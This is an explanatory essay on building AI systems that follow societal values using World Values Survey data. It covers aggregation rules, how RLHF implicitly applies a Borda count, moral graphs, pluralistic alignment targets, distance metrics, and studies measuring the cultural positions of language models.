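Published percentages alone don't show whether different majorities support the premises and the conclusion. The WVS releases each respondent's full set of answers, so designers can check this where the survey included all the linked questions. It rarely includes questions about what an AI system should do, so designers would usually have to supply the conclusion themselves.

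### Ethical choices before the data

Baum argues that designers who promise to follow society's values can't avoid making ethical judgements of their own. Before collecting any data, they must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). These choices can lead to many different aggregate views of society.

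Designers who use the WVS accept its limits on who takes part, including its exclusion of children. Baum points out that about a quarter of humans are under 15. He also discusses future generations, animals and sufficiently advanced AI systems, none of which can answer a questionnaire. Parents may speak for their children's interests, but studies usually find that people value future generations less than the present one.

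How values are measured matters just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value gains and losses when they come later. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of this variation came from the type of gain or loss, but much of it seemed to come from the method. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her behaviour, but save energy if it asked for her opinion.

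Baum argues that somebody has to set up the process before an AI system or a vote can settle these questions. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

The assisted-dying example illustrates the regress. Suppose the 100 people vote on which of the four rules to use, and rate each rule by the policy it would produce. Applying plurality to these votes selects plurality, and the same is true of the Borda count, the median and the mean, so the vote doesn't settle which rule the designers should use.

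Baum concludes that the choice between following society and building in a fixed ethical view matters less than these prior decisions. He is right that designers can't avoid them, but consulting people is still useful. A team that commits to a rule in advance gives up control over many outcomes. It can also apply several rules and see where the results differ. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, the choice of rule hardly matters.

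Announcing the rule in advance does invite manipulation. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could try to bias a system by changing the society whose values it follows, even through fertility policy or genocide. Designers would also need an ethical view, which the aggregate can't provide, to tell such manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

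### The rule inside preference learning

Many AI developers have already chosen a rule for combining people's values, perhaps without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to combine different people's views only implicitly or indirectly.

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to give each response a score that predicts these choices, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. If people disagree about which response is better, the reward model still has to combine their choices into a single score for each response.

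Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting scores rank responses by Borda count. The reason is fairly simple. The standard model assumes that people prefer response *y* to response *z* with this probability:

P(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *y* − score of *z*))

At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals the rate at which people actually preferred it. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, which is what Borda points count. In the assisted-dying example, stating the law would win 200 of its 300 comparisons, so it would get the highest score.

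The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score. Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, which can break basic guarantees. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can sometimes rank a response that everyone prefers below the alternative. Some developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before training. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes.

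Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But users prefer the answer without the information in four comparisons out of five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They also prove that no method can reliably recover average utility from such comparisons alone.

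Underweighting strong feelings isn't always a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single one, so developers can see where hidden disagreement affects the results.

Another weakness of the Borda count is that near-copies of an option can change the result, and chatbots produce near-copies all the time. Suppose somebody adds a reworded version of "refer the patient to a counsellor" to the four policies, and everyone ranks it just below the original. With five policies, a first place is worth 4 points. The original counsellor policy then gets 270 points and stating the law gets 265, so the winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind.

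### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the aggregation rule explicitly, and they outline several ways to build it into training. In one, a jury ranks the possible responses to each prompt, and a stated voting rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the population and combine them. In a more radical version, the simulated vote would take place whenever a user asks something.

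Survey data could supply the people to simulate, since the WVS records age, education and religion alongside each person's answers. But simulated jurors would often misrepresent those people, just as the models in the IndieValueCatalog tests often mispredicted respondents' answers. Random errors may partly cancel out across a large jury, but a tendency to make minorities resemble the majority would not cancel out.

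Surveys have one advantage over ordinary RLHF data: they record many answers from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each type of view. Developers can then apply whatever rule they consider fair, including one that protects minorities.

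Halpern and colleagues also describe a rule called a maximal lottery, which can handle cycles. It picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no alternative would beat the lottery in majority comparisons. For the cycle among order, free speech and stable prices, it gives each aim a probability of one-third. This avoids an arbitrary winner, but users who ask the same question would get different answers by chance.

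### Asking which value is wiser

Another approach is to ask people to judge values against one another instead of counting how many hold each. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues against averaging because it ignores context and moral learning. A value that suits a single person in a city may not suit a parent in a small town. People also revise their values as they gain experience, so an average mixes what they have learned with views that some of them have outgrown.

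Their alternative is a moral graph, a network in which arrows lead from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given context. They built one with 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions for a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or one about weapons at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

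GPT-4, a language model, interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their life. It then summarised their answers on a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of them and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

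To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. It models a person who keeps following arrows from one value to another that people consider wiser, with occasional random jumps, and it ranks values by how much time she spends at each. If people consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the arrow from B to A also raises D's score.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair after seeing the values just above and below it. The process scored higher on all the questions about legitimacy than Collective Constitutional AI, a method in which people vote on written principles for a chatbot.

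The researchers also report some evidence that the graph brings out expertise. They found 60 interviews in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. These women's most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The result is interesting, but the evidence is thin because it concerns one value that appeared in about 13 of those interviews (22%).

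The moral graph still aggregates people's judgments, using majority votes to decide which arrows exist and PageRank to combine them. Its main innovation is asking people whether a value is wiser, which invites them to consider reasons that asking whether they agree doesn't.

A more serious problem is that Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants saw a case for only one direction. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing another group equally persuasive stories in which people move the opposite way. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's writing.

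The definition of a value also removes some of the conflict before the values are combined. The researchers treat "abortion is murder" as a slogan and look for a more personal concern behind it. This probably helps people find common ground, but some participants may mean the statement literally and consider it the most important thing for the chatbot to know. Their approval of a values card doesn't show that they would accept a chatbot that followed the graph, and the study didn't train one.

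Klingefjord and colleagues expect that some disputes have no wiser value that both sides would accept. Such disputes should appear as cycles in the graph. They found only one small cycle among their American participants and left its arrows out. They don't know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. For conflicts that remain, they suggest going back to voting or building separate models for people who disagree.

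## Targets that preserve disagreement

Designers can build separate models for people who disagree instead of merging their values. Other ways of building a pluralistic target produce systems that behave very differently.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
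- A steerably pluralistic model adopts whichever perspective someone chooses for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a certain population do.

A contested WVS question makes them easier to compare. Interviewers ask whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The IHSN, an international network that catalogues household surveys, lists the Malaysian answers from 2018, and its Egyptian file covers the same year:

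| Answer | Malaysia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 19.7% | 67.4% |
| Agree | 28.1% | 22.0% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| Disagree | 16.3% | 4.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 10.6% | 1.2% |

These are unweighted shares of the respondents, so the true figures for each population may differ a little.

### What the survey supplies for each form

For an Overton-pluralistic target, designers need to know which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. The WVS can supply the level of support, but somebody has to choose the minimum. With a 10% minimum, an assistant for Egypt would leave out the view that men should not have priority for scarce jobs, because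 only 5.8% of respondents held it. In the IHSN file for the United States, only 4.7% agreed that men should have priority, so an assistant there would leave out that view.

The survey also doesn't contain people's arguments, which an assistant would need to present each view fairly. Giving every view equal space can create a false balance, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. An assistant can use the survey for this, and saying "about 48% of Malaysians agree and 27% disagree" is more informative than saying "opinions differ."

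A steerable target needs a list of perspectives and evidence of what each one implies. The WVS can provide both through respondents' background details and their answers. But if a model is told to answer as a Malaysian would, no single answer is faithful. A model that always gave the most common answer would say "agree", which 72% of the sample didn't choose. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extends steerability to how strongly a model expresses a value. The difference between "agree" and "agree strongly" could provide a rough setting for that strength, subject to the usual problems with how people use scales. Designers would still have to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

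A distributional target is the survey table itself, so the survey supplies nearly everything needed. The main thing missing is the choice of population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should match, which can't be determined from the survey. It's also unclear how much a distributional target helps an individual user. A chatbot that matched Malaysian answers would tell about one user in five that it strongly agrees with giving men priority, and one in ten that it strongly disagrees. That is useful for testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, but not for someone who wants advice.

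The forms can also conflict. If every reply presents both sides, the replies no longer vary as people's answers do. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that after alignment training, Llama 2 models more often presented both sides of a contested question, while their replies to the same question became more alike.

### Measuring the distance to a population

To train or score a model on a distributional target, designers need a number for how far its answers are from the population's. The simplest is total variation:

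Total variation = ½ Σ |*p*(answer) − *q*(answer)|

Here *p* is the population's share for each answer and *q* is the model's. The result is the proportion of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far each answer would have to move along the scale. For five ordered answers it is:

Wasserstein = ¼ Σ |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)|, summed over *k* = 1 to 4

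*P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares giving one of the first *k* answers. Dividing by 4, the number of steps on the scale, makes 1 the largest possible distance. Three invented models show how the measures differ:

| | Malaysia | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 19.7% | 34.7% | 4.7% | 20% |
| Agree | 28.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 20% |
| Neither | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% | 20% |
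| Disagree | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 20% |
| Disagree strongly | 10.6% | 10.6% | 25.6% | 20% |
| Total variation | | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Wasserstein | | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Models X and Y each get 15% of the answers wrong. Model X turns some "agree" answers into "agree strongly", while Model Y turns "agree strongly" into "disagree strongly". Total variation treats these errors as equally bad, but the Wasserstein distance is four times as large for Model Y.

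The Wasserstein distance needs answers in a meaningful order, which the data files don't always provide. In the IHSN file for China, "agree" is coded 1, "disagree" 2 and "neither" 3. A program that used these codes as positions would place undecided people beyond those who disagree.

*Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), scores models against WVS answers with another measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually written Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*). As a model's probability for "disagree strongly" approached zero, this score would grow without limit, whereas total variation would rise by only about 0.11. Designers who worry about a model erasing minority views therefore have a reason to prefer Kullback–Leibler divergence.

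Model Z picks answers at random, yet it scores better than both other models on total variation. Its Wasserstein distance is 0.08 from Malaysia and 0.38 from Egypt. It has learned nothing about either country and looks closer to Malaysia only because Malaysians disagree more. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that real models' measured closeness to a group was highly correlated with how evenly the group's answers were spread. A distance score means little unless designers compare it with the score of a model that answers at random.

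### Combinations that nobody holds

Even a distance of zero on every question isn't enough. Suppose half of a population says yes to both of two questions and the other half says no to both. The marginal distribution of each question, meaning the share giving each answer, is 50–50. A model that answers the questions independently can match both marginals perfectly and still get the joint distribution, the share giving each combination, badly wrong:

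| Combination | Population | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

Half of the model's simulated people hold combinations of views that nobody in the population holds. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.5, although it is zero for each question taken separately. If ten questions divided the population in the same way, only 2 in 1,024 simulated people would hold a combination of views found in the population.

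Marginals, the response totals for each question, limit how many people can have given any combination of answers. In the Egyptian sample of 1,200, 1,073 people agreed that men should have more right than women to scarce jobs. The IHSN file also shows that 769 chose 6 to 10 on a ten-point scale for how essential it is to democracy that women have the same rights as men. So at least 1,073 + 769 − 1,200 = 642 people gave both answers, and at most 769 did. Designers need the individual records to narrow this range.

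*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested whether steered models reproduce the relationships between answers. It used 193 questions from the seventh WVS wave and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. A small language model, Phi-3, answered for each group in two ways. The first was persona prompting, where the prompt states whose perspective to take. The second was OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group, trained on Reddit posts from that group.

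Averaged over the questions, OpinionGPT's marginals were closer to the survey's than the unsteered model's were for all ten groups. For eight of the groups, OpinionGPT improved on the unsteered model more than persona prompting did.

The researchers then calculated each group's average answer to each ordered question. For every pair of questions, they measured whether the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. Finally, they correlated the models' pattern of relationships with the real one, both for single questions and for 12 broad topics:

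| Comparison with the survey's pattern | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompting | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Survey data with the links between questions scrambled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method that was better at matching single questions was worse at reproducing how they are related, and neither came close to the survey. (On the typical size of the errors, OpinionGPT did slightly better for questions and worse for topics.)

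This is good evidence that marginal scores can hide a serious failure, but it doesn't test the two-question example directly. The correlations are between the averages of ten groups, and such correlations don't necessarily hold among individuals. The models also answered each question separately, so there were no simulated individuals whose combinations of answers could be checked. Williams and colleagues suggest generating whole questionnaires, in which each answer depends on the earlier ones. They used a single small model, so larger ones may do better.

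Matching every combination of answers is impossible. Five questions with five possible answers each have 3,125 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the Malaysian sample. Designers have to choose which relationships between questions matter, for example when the system will need to consider those questions together.

### From what people value to what a system should do

Suppose a model matched Egypt's answers perfectly, including the combinations. An Egyptian company now wants an AI system to choose between applicants, and someone argues as follows:

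1. Nearly nine in ten Egyptian respondents say that men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.
2. An AI system should act on the values that most people in its society hold.
3. Therefore, the system should prefer men when jobs are scarce.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, which isn't a survey finding. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) explain that purely descriptive premises can't validly imply a conclusion about what ought to happen. They use "mimetic" for alignment that imitates people's behaviour or opinions, and list survey results among its inputs.

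They accept that a premise such as "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise for two reasons. People often cheat, so machines that imitated them would do harm, and people themselves don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

The point about cheating is weaker against surveys than against behavioural data, because many people who cheat would tell an interviewer that cheating is wrong. But this doesn't apply to the jobs question, where respondents gave the troubling view as their considered answer. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker give a historical example that is closer to the jobs question. In 1838, delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, and an accurate record of the delegates' values would not have made that decision right.

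Trainers might try to make the second premise hold by removing unacceptable answers from the data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the system's norms would then come from the trainers' principles, which they would need to justify.

More data wouldn't help either. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a person's choice may reflect deep conviction, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and no amount of behavioural data can show which. That seems too strong, since interviewing people again can help distinguish a whim from a conviction. But the paper's main claim is right. A survey of a million Egyptians would give a more precise figure for the first premise without making the second premise more plausible.

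The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) judges the same answers by a different standard, one of equality that comes from outside the survey. According to its *GSNI 2023 technical note* (2023), UNDP's index of gender norms treats agreement that men have more right to a job as an indicator of bias. *Decade of Stagnation* (2023), also from UNDP, reports that almost nine in ten people worldwide hold at least one of the biases the index measures. If majority opinion determined what is right, favouring men for scarce jobs couldn't be a bias in Egypt, where most respondents agree with it.

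### Four replies

Designers could respond to the Egyptian case in at least four ways, all of which need a premise that the survey can't supply:

| Reply | What the hiring system does | Premise from outside the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the survey result | Prefers men | Majority opinion has authority over this decision |
| Set a floor of rights | Treats applicants equally, if the floor covers employment | People have these rights whatever the majority thinks |
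| Look for an overlapping consensus | Follows any shared principle that covers hiring | Agreement among free and equal people is binding |
| Use people's views after reflection | Depends on what they conclude | Reflective views have more authority than immediate ones |

The best case for accepting the result is that foreign engineers have no right to overrule Egyptians about Egypt. However, a survey is a poor substitute for a democratic decision. Nobody told the respondents that their answers might determine who gets a job, and they could not debate the question or hear from those who would lose. The rule is also unstable where opinion is divided. The IHSN file for Jordan shows 81.4% in agreement, but in the Chinese sample 45.0% agreed and 48.2% disagreed. That gap is within the margin of error, so a slightly different sample could have reversed the policy.

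Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that some oppressive practices justify limits on AI even when those practices have wide support in a society. Human rights are his most developed candidate for these limits. People have justified human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, so a minimum set of rights needn't impose one culture's philosophy on everyone.

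It is difficult to decide how high to set the floor. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but rule out only certain actions, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. A floor that covered only physical violence would let the hiring system prefer men. One that included equal treatment at work would forbid that preference, but would contradict the views of 89% of the sample. Designers who choose the higher floor have to defend it by argument.

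An overlapping consensus, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, might avoid that confrontation. People with different religions and philosophies can agree on principles for a particular subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel considers whether AI ethics has reached such a consensus. He cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But the principles meant different things in different documents, companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. He concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

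Surveys can test whether apparent agreement is real. In a 22-country survey from 2010, the Pew Research Center found that solid majorities supported gender equality, but majorities in only 11 countries rejected giving men priority when jobs were scarce. More than half of the Egyptian sample called women's equal rights at least fairly essential to democracy and also favoured men for scarce jobs, although calling something essential to democracy isn't quite the same as endorsing it. A consensus on "equal rights" would therefore not settle what the hiring system should do. Rawls's approach begins with the conviction that people are free and equal, which already counts against giving men priority.

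Reflection could change some answers. A man who believes that women's employment leaves families without an income might reconsider after seeing evidence that it doesn't. Researchers could give a sample of people balanced information, let them discuss it and ask the question again. But Gabriel points out that an informed, rational person could still have almost any goal, including a harmful one. Someone who thinks that God made men responsible for supporting their families may give the same answer after a week of discussion.

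Gabriel also discusses a more demanding kind of reflection, Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a man or a woman would have little reason to put men first. The answer is clear mainly because the thought experiment removes the information that lets people favour their own group. The claim that this is a fair way to choose principles is also a moral premise.

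For the hiring system, a floor of rights is the most practical reply, because designers can apply it before people have reached consensus or reflected on their values. Surveys would still matter above the floor. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker favour a hybrid that takes its standard from ethical principles and uses observation to supply the facts needed to apply it. For example, to apply the principle that interviews must not humiliate applicants, designers need to know which questions Egyptians find humiliating.

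### One person, several groups

A steerable system that lets each person have her own perspective does not necessarily avoid these disputes, because surveys describe groups and everyone belongs to several. Suppose Aisyah, a 27-year-old Malaysian graduate with a low income, asks an assistant whether it would be selfish to apply for a job that her unemployed brother-in-law wants. Pew Research Center's *People with lower incomes say men have more right to a job* (2019) also reports that women are more likely than men to see gender equality as very important. Steering by her income could therefore push the advice towards leaving the job to him, while steering by her sex could push it towards applying.

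Sorensen and colleagues suggest considering a person's attributes together, but this quickly leaves few matching respondents. If half of the 1,313 Malaysian respondents are women, a fifth of those are near Aisyah's age and a quarter of those are graduates, about 33 people remain. Their answers have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which would grow if the designers also considered income or religion.

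Somebody also has to decide which attributes to include. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) asked a model to answer from the viewpoints of 188 combinations of age, nationality and sex. They didn't include religion, although many people would consider it the most important attribute.

Letting Aisyah choose the perspective is usually best, because the advice is for her. She could pick a religious perspective for one question and a professional one for another, or ask the assistant to ignore her demographics. This works less well for the hiring system, where the employer would choose the perspective and the applicants would bear the consequences. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that AI systems should embody principles widely endorsed by the people whose lives they affect. By that standard, the employer shouldn't be the only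 one to choose the hiring system's values.

### When the system can take only one action

Suppose a Malaysian company has one post and two equally qualified applicants, a man and a woman. The system can describe the range of opinion to a manager, but it can't give the job to both applicants. It also couldn't sensibly match the distribution of answers by giving men priority in 48% of its decisions. Applicants would then face a lottery between two incompatible rules, and neither side asked for a lottery.

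Sorensen and colleagues describe a better option for cases that need one result. Designers model each member of a jury separately, then combine the jurors' utilities *u* with a welfare function:

*w* = ((1/*n*) Σ *u*^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

The parameter α sets how much weight the worst-off jurors get. At 0, the function is the ordinary average. At 1, where the formula above is undefined, it becomes the *n*th root of the product of the utilities. As α grows towards infinity, the function approaches the lowest utility. If three jurors give one hiring rule utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and give another 5, 5 and 5, the first rule wins at α = 0 with a score of 6.3 against 5, but the second wins at α = 1 with a score of 5 against 4.3.

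The jury keeps the disagreement visible until the final step, so a rejected applicant could at least find out whose judgements counted and challenge the choice of α. The system still follows one rule when it acts. It could pass the decision to the manager, who would also have to choose one applicant.

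## What AI models learn from survey data

Since 2023, researchers have scored AI models against survey data and trained models on it. Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model can predict how a population would answer, that training can move the model's own answers towards that population's, and that the trained model will act on the population's values in situations the surveys didn't cover. A company that wanted its hiring system to follow Malaysian values would need all three to be true, but there is less evidence for each claim than for the one before it.

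### Where models stand when nobody steers them

In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the WVS and Pew's international surveys. They compared the probability that a language model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Prompting it to answer like someone from China or Russia moved its answers closer to those countries' responses, but its explanations sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak that language.

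A year later, Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. All five models' answers fell near those of the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as an average person from a given country, the answers moved closer to that country in 71–81% of cases.

In June 2026, The Economist repeated the exercise with 25 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular, and more concerned about the environment and civil rights, than the average respondent in every country surveyed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were even further out on the map than Sweden. Only Talkie, a model trained on texts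 from before 1931, was outside the right-hand half of the map, and even it was less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa.

Being "beyond Sweden" is less extreme than it sounds, because a country's average includes dissenters and a model that gives one answer has none. Many individual Swedes would also be beyond the Swedish average. Suppose 80% of a country's people rate homosexuality 10 on the ten-point scale and 20% rate it 1. The national average is 8.2, so a model that answers 10 is beyond the average but agrees with 80% of the people.

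Cautious answers could also make models look more secular than they are. Midpoint answers would give a country a secular score almost as high as Sweden's, but a self-expression score no higher than the average country's, so the models' high self-expression scores need another explanation. Talkie's position suggests that the training text matters, although one unusual model can't establish this. A developer's nationality seems to matter less. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese language models, and the position of Alibaba's Qwen is consistent with that.

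### The same question in another format

All of these tests assume that a model's answers are fairly stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) checked this in *Randomness, Not Representation* with five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with data from 15 countries and changed only the format. The options ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the models had to reply with either a number or the text of the option.

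The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than that, even though the meaning of the questions stayed the same.

Some of this is easy to fix. A model that favors whichever option comes first will look devout when "very important" is at the top of the list and secular when it's at the bottom. Averaging its answers over both orders removes this bias. A position on the map that comes from a single layout is not very reliable.

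The question format can even determine whether a model appears to have a preference at all. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that forced it to choose, and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values across 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask. I think this conclusion is a little too strong, because a neutral answer can hide a bias that might still affect the model's decisions, although the forced answers can't establish that bias either.

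They also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to predict the rest. They grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's current dimensions, then by only some of them. With very few dimensions, the groups matched the six-dimension groups about as badly as random groups would. This happened with both the real national data and the models' imitations of it. If a model matches Indians on one dimension, that is weak evidence that it matches them on the others.

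Finally, the researchers told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt (the text a model receives), the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as those were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. Some gap is unavoidable because each model answer must be a single option, while a country's average can fall between two. By a rough calculation, this alone would produce a ratio of only about 1.3.

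These models are now old, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that surveying models is pointless. But the problem remains. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rank moral statements, rewording the prompt greatly changed the ranking.

### Predicting how a country would answer

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, made the wording of the request the object of the experiment. They used 101 WVS questions and 13 groups, each defined by a country and an interview language, such as Egyptians interviewed in Arabic. Four models answered each question under four conditions:

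- The question appears in the group's language, with no country mentioned.
- The user says which country they are from.
- The user asks the model to answer as if it were from that country.
- The user asks how someone from that country would answer.

The researchers measured how far each answer was from the group's real distribution of answers, on a scale of 0 to 1. They subtracted this distance from the distance for the model's ordinary answer in English. A positive result means the request moved the model towards the group.

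| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the models and tied with role-play for Claude. Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 doesn't mean much, because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

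The gains look small, with GPT-5.4's average distance falling from 0.343 to 0.270. But even a perfect forecaster couldn't get close to zero, because each model gave a single answer for a population whose members disagree. In the Malaysian sample on whether men have more right to scarce jobs, the best single answer is "neither agree nor disagree", which has a distance of 0.26. In the Egyptian sample, where answers were more uniform, the best is "agree strongly", with a distance of 0.13. The scores therefore show which request works better, but not how well a model can predict a population's answers. To measure that, researchers should ask it for the percentage of people who chose each answer.

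The models did best on religion. GPT-5.4's gain from prediction was 0.187 on questions about religion and science, more than twice its overall gain. They did worst on trust in institutions and some questions about democracy. They also did poorly on countries whose answers were close to the models' default answers. Asking Qwen to predict British, Canadian or American answers moved its answers further from those of all three countries. So models seem to predict the obvious differences between countries better than the subtle ones.

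A model built for a particular language didn't necessarily do better. In Russian, the prediction gain was 0.010 for YandexGPT-5-Lite and 0.081 for GPT-5.4. Predictions by the Arabic model Jais moved away from the real answers. YandexGPT-5-Lite and Jais are both small models, so this isn't a fair test of whether local training helps.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may come from errors in the survey data. GPT-5.4 failed to predict the high trust in institutions reported in China, but the list experiment there suggested that the published figure may partly reflect respondents' caution.

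Models may also predict answers well because they saw the results during training, since the seventh WVS wave has been public for years. A model that has memorised those results can't use them to predict answers to a question that no survey has asked. Wave 8 offers a cleaner test, because researchers could record models' predictions before the cross-national file appears. For now, the evidence that models can predict a population's answers is fairly good for large differences over religion, but weak for institutions and for countries that resemble each other.

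### Turning answers into training data

A model that correctly predicts what most Egyptians would say needn't hold that view itself. To change a model's own answers, developers usually train it, and a row of numbers from a survey is poor material for training a chatbot. PLURAL, the dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, turns the numbers into conversations:

1. Draw 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the joint EVS/WVS data for 2017–2022, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
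2. Keep only the 41 groups of questions that pass the filter for prescriptive beliefs.
3. For each person and group of questions, give a language model the person's background and answers. It writes five everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that the person should prefer and one that they should reject.
4. Have a language model expand both replies into full chatbot answers.

Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 pairs of replies, but five dilemmas per question group, across 41 groups and 2,000 people, would make 410,000.

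In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it. But survey respondents only reported whether they had joined such strikes, might do so or never would. Someone who would never strike herself might still want a worker in danger to hear the case for striking. The language model has to infer from her survey answer what advice she would want the worker to get.

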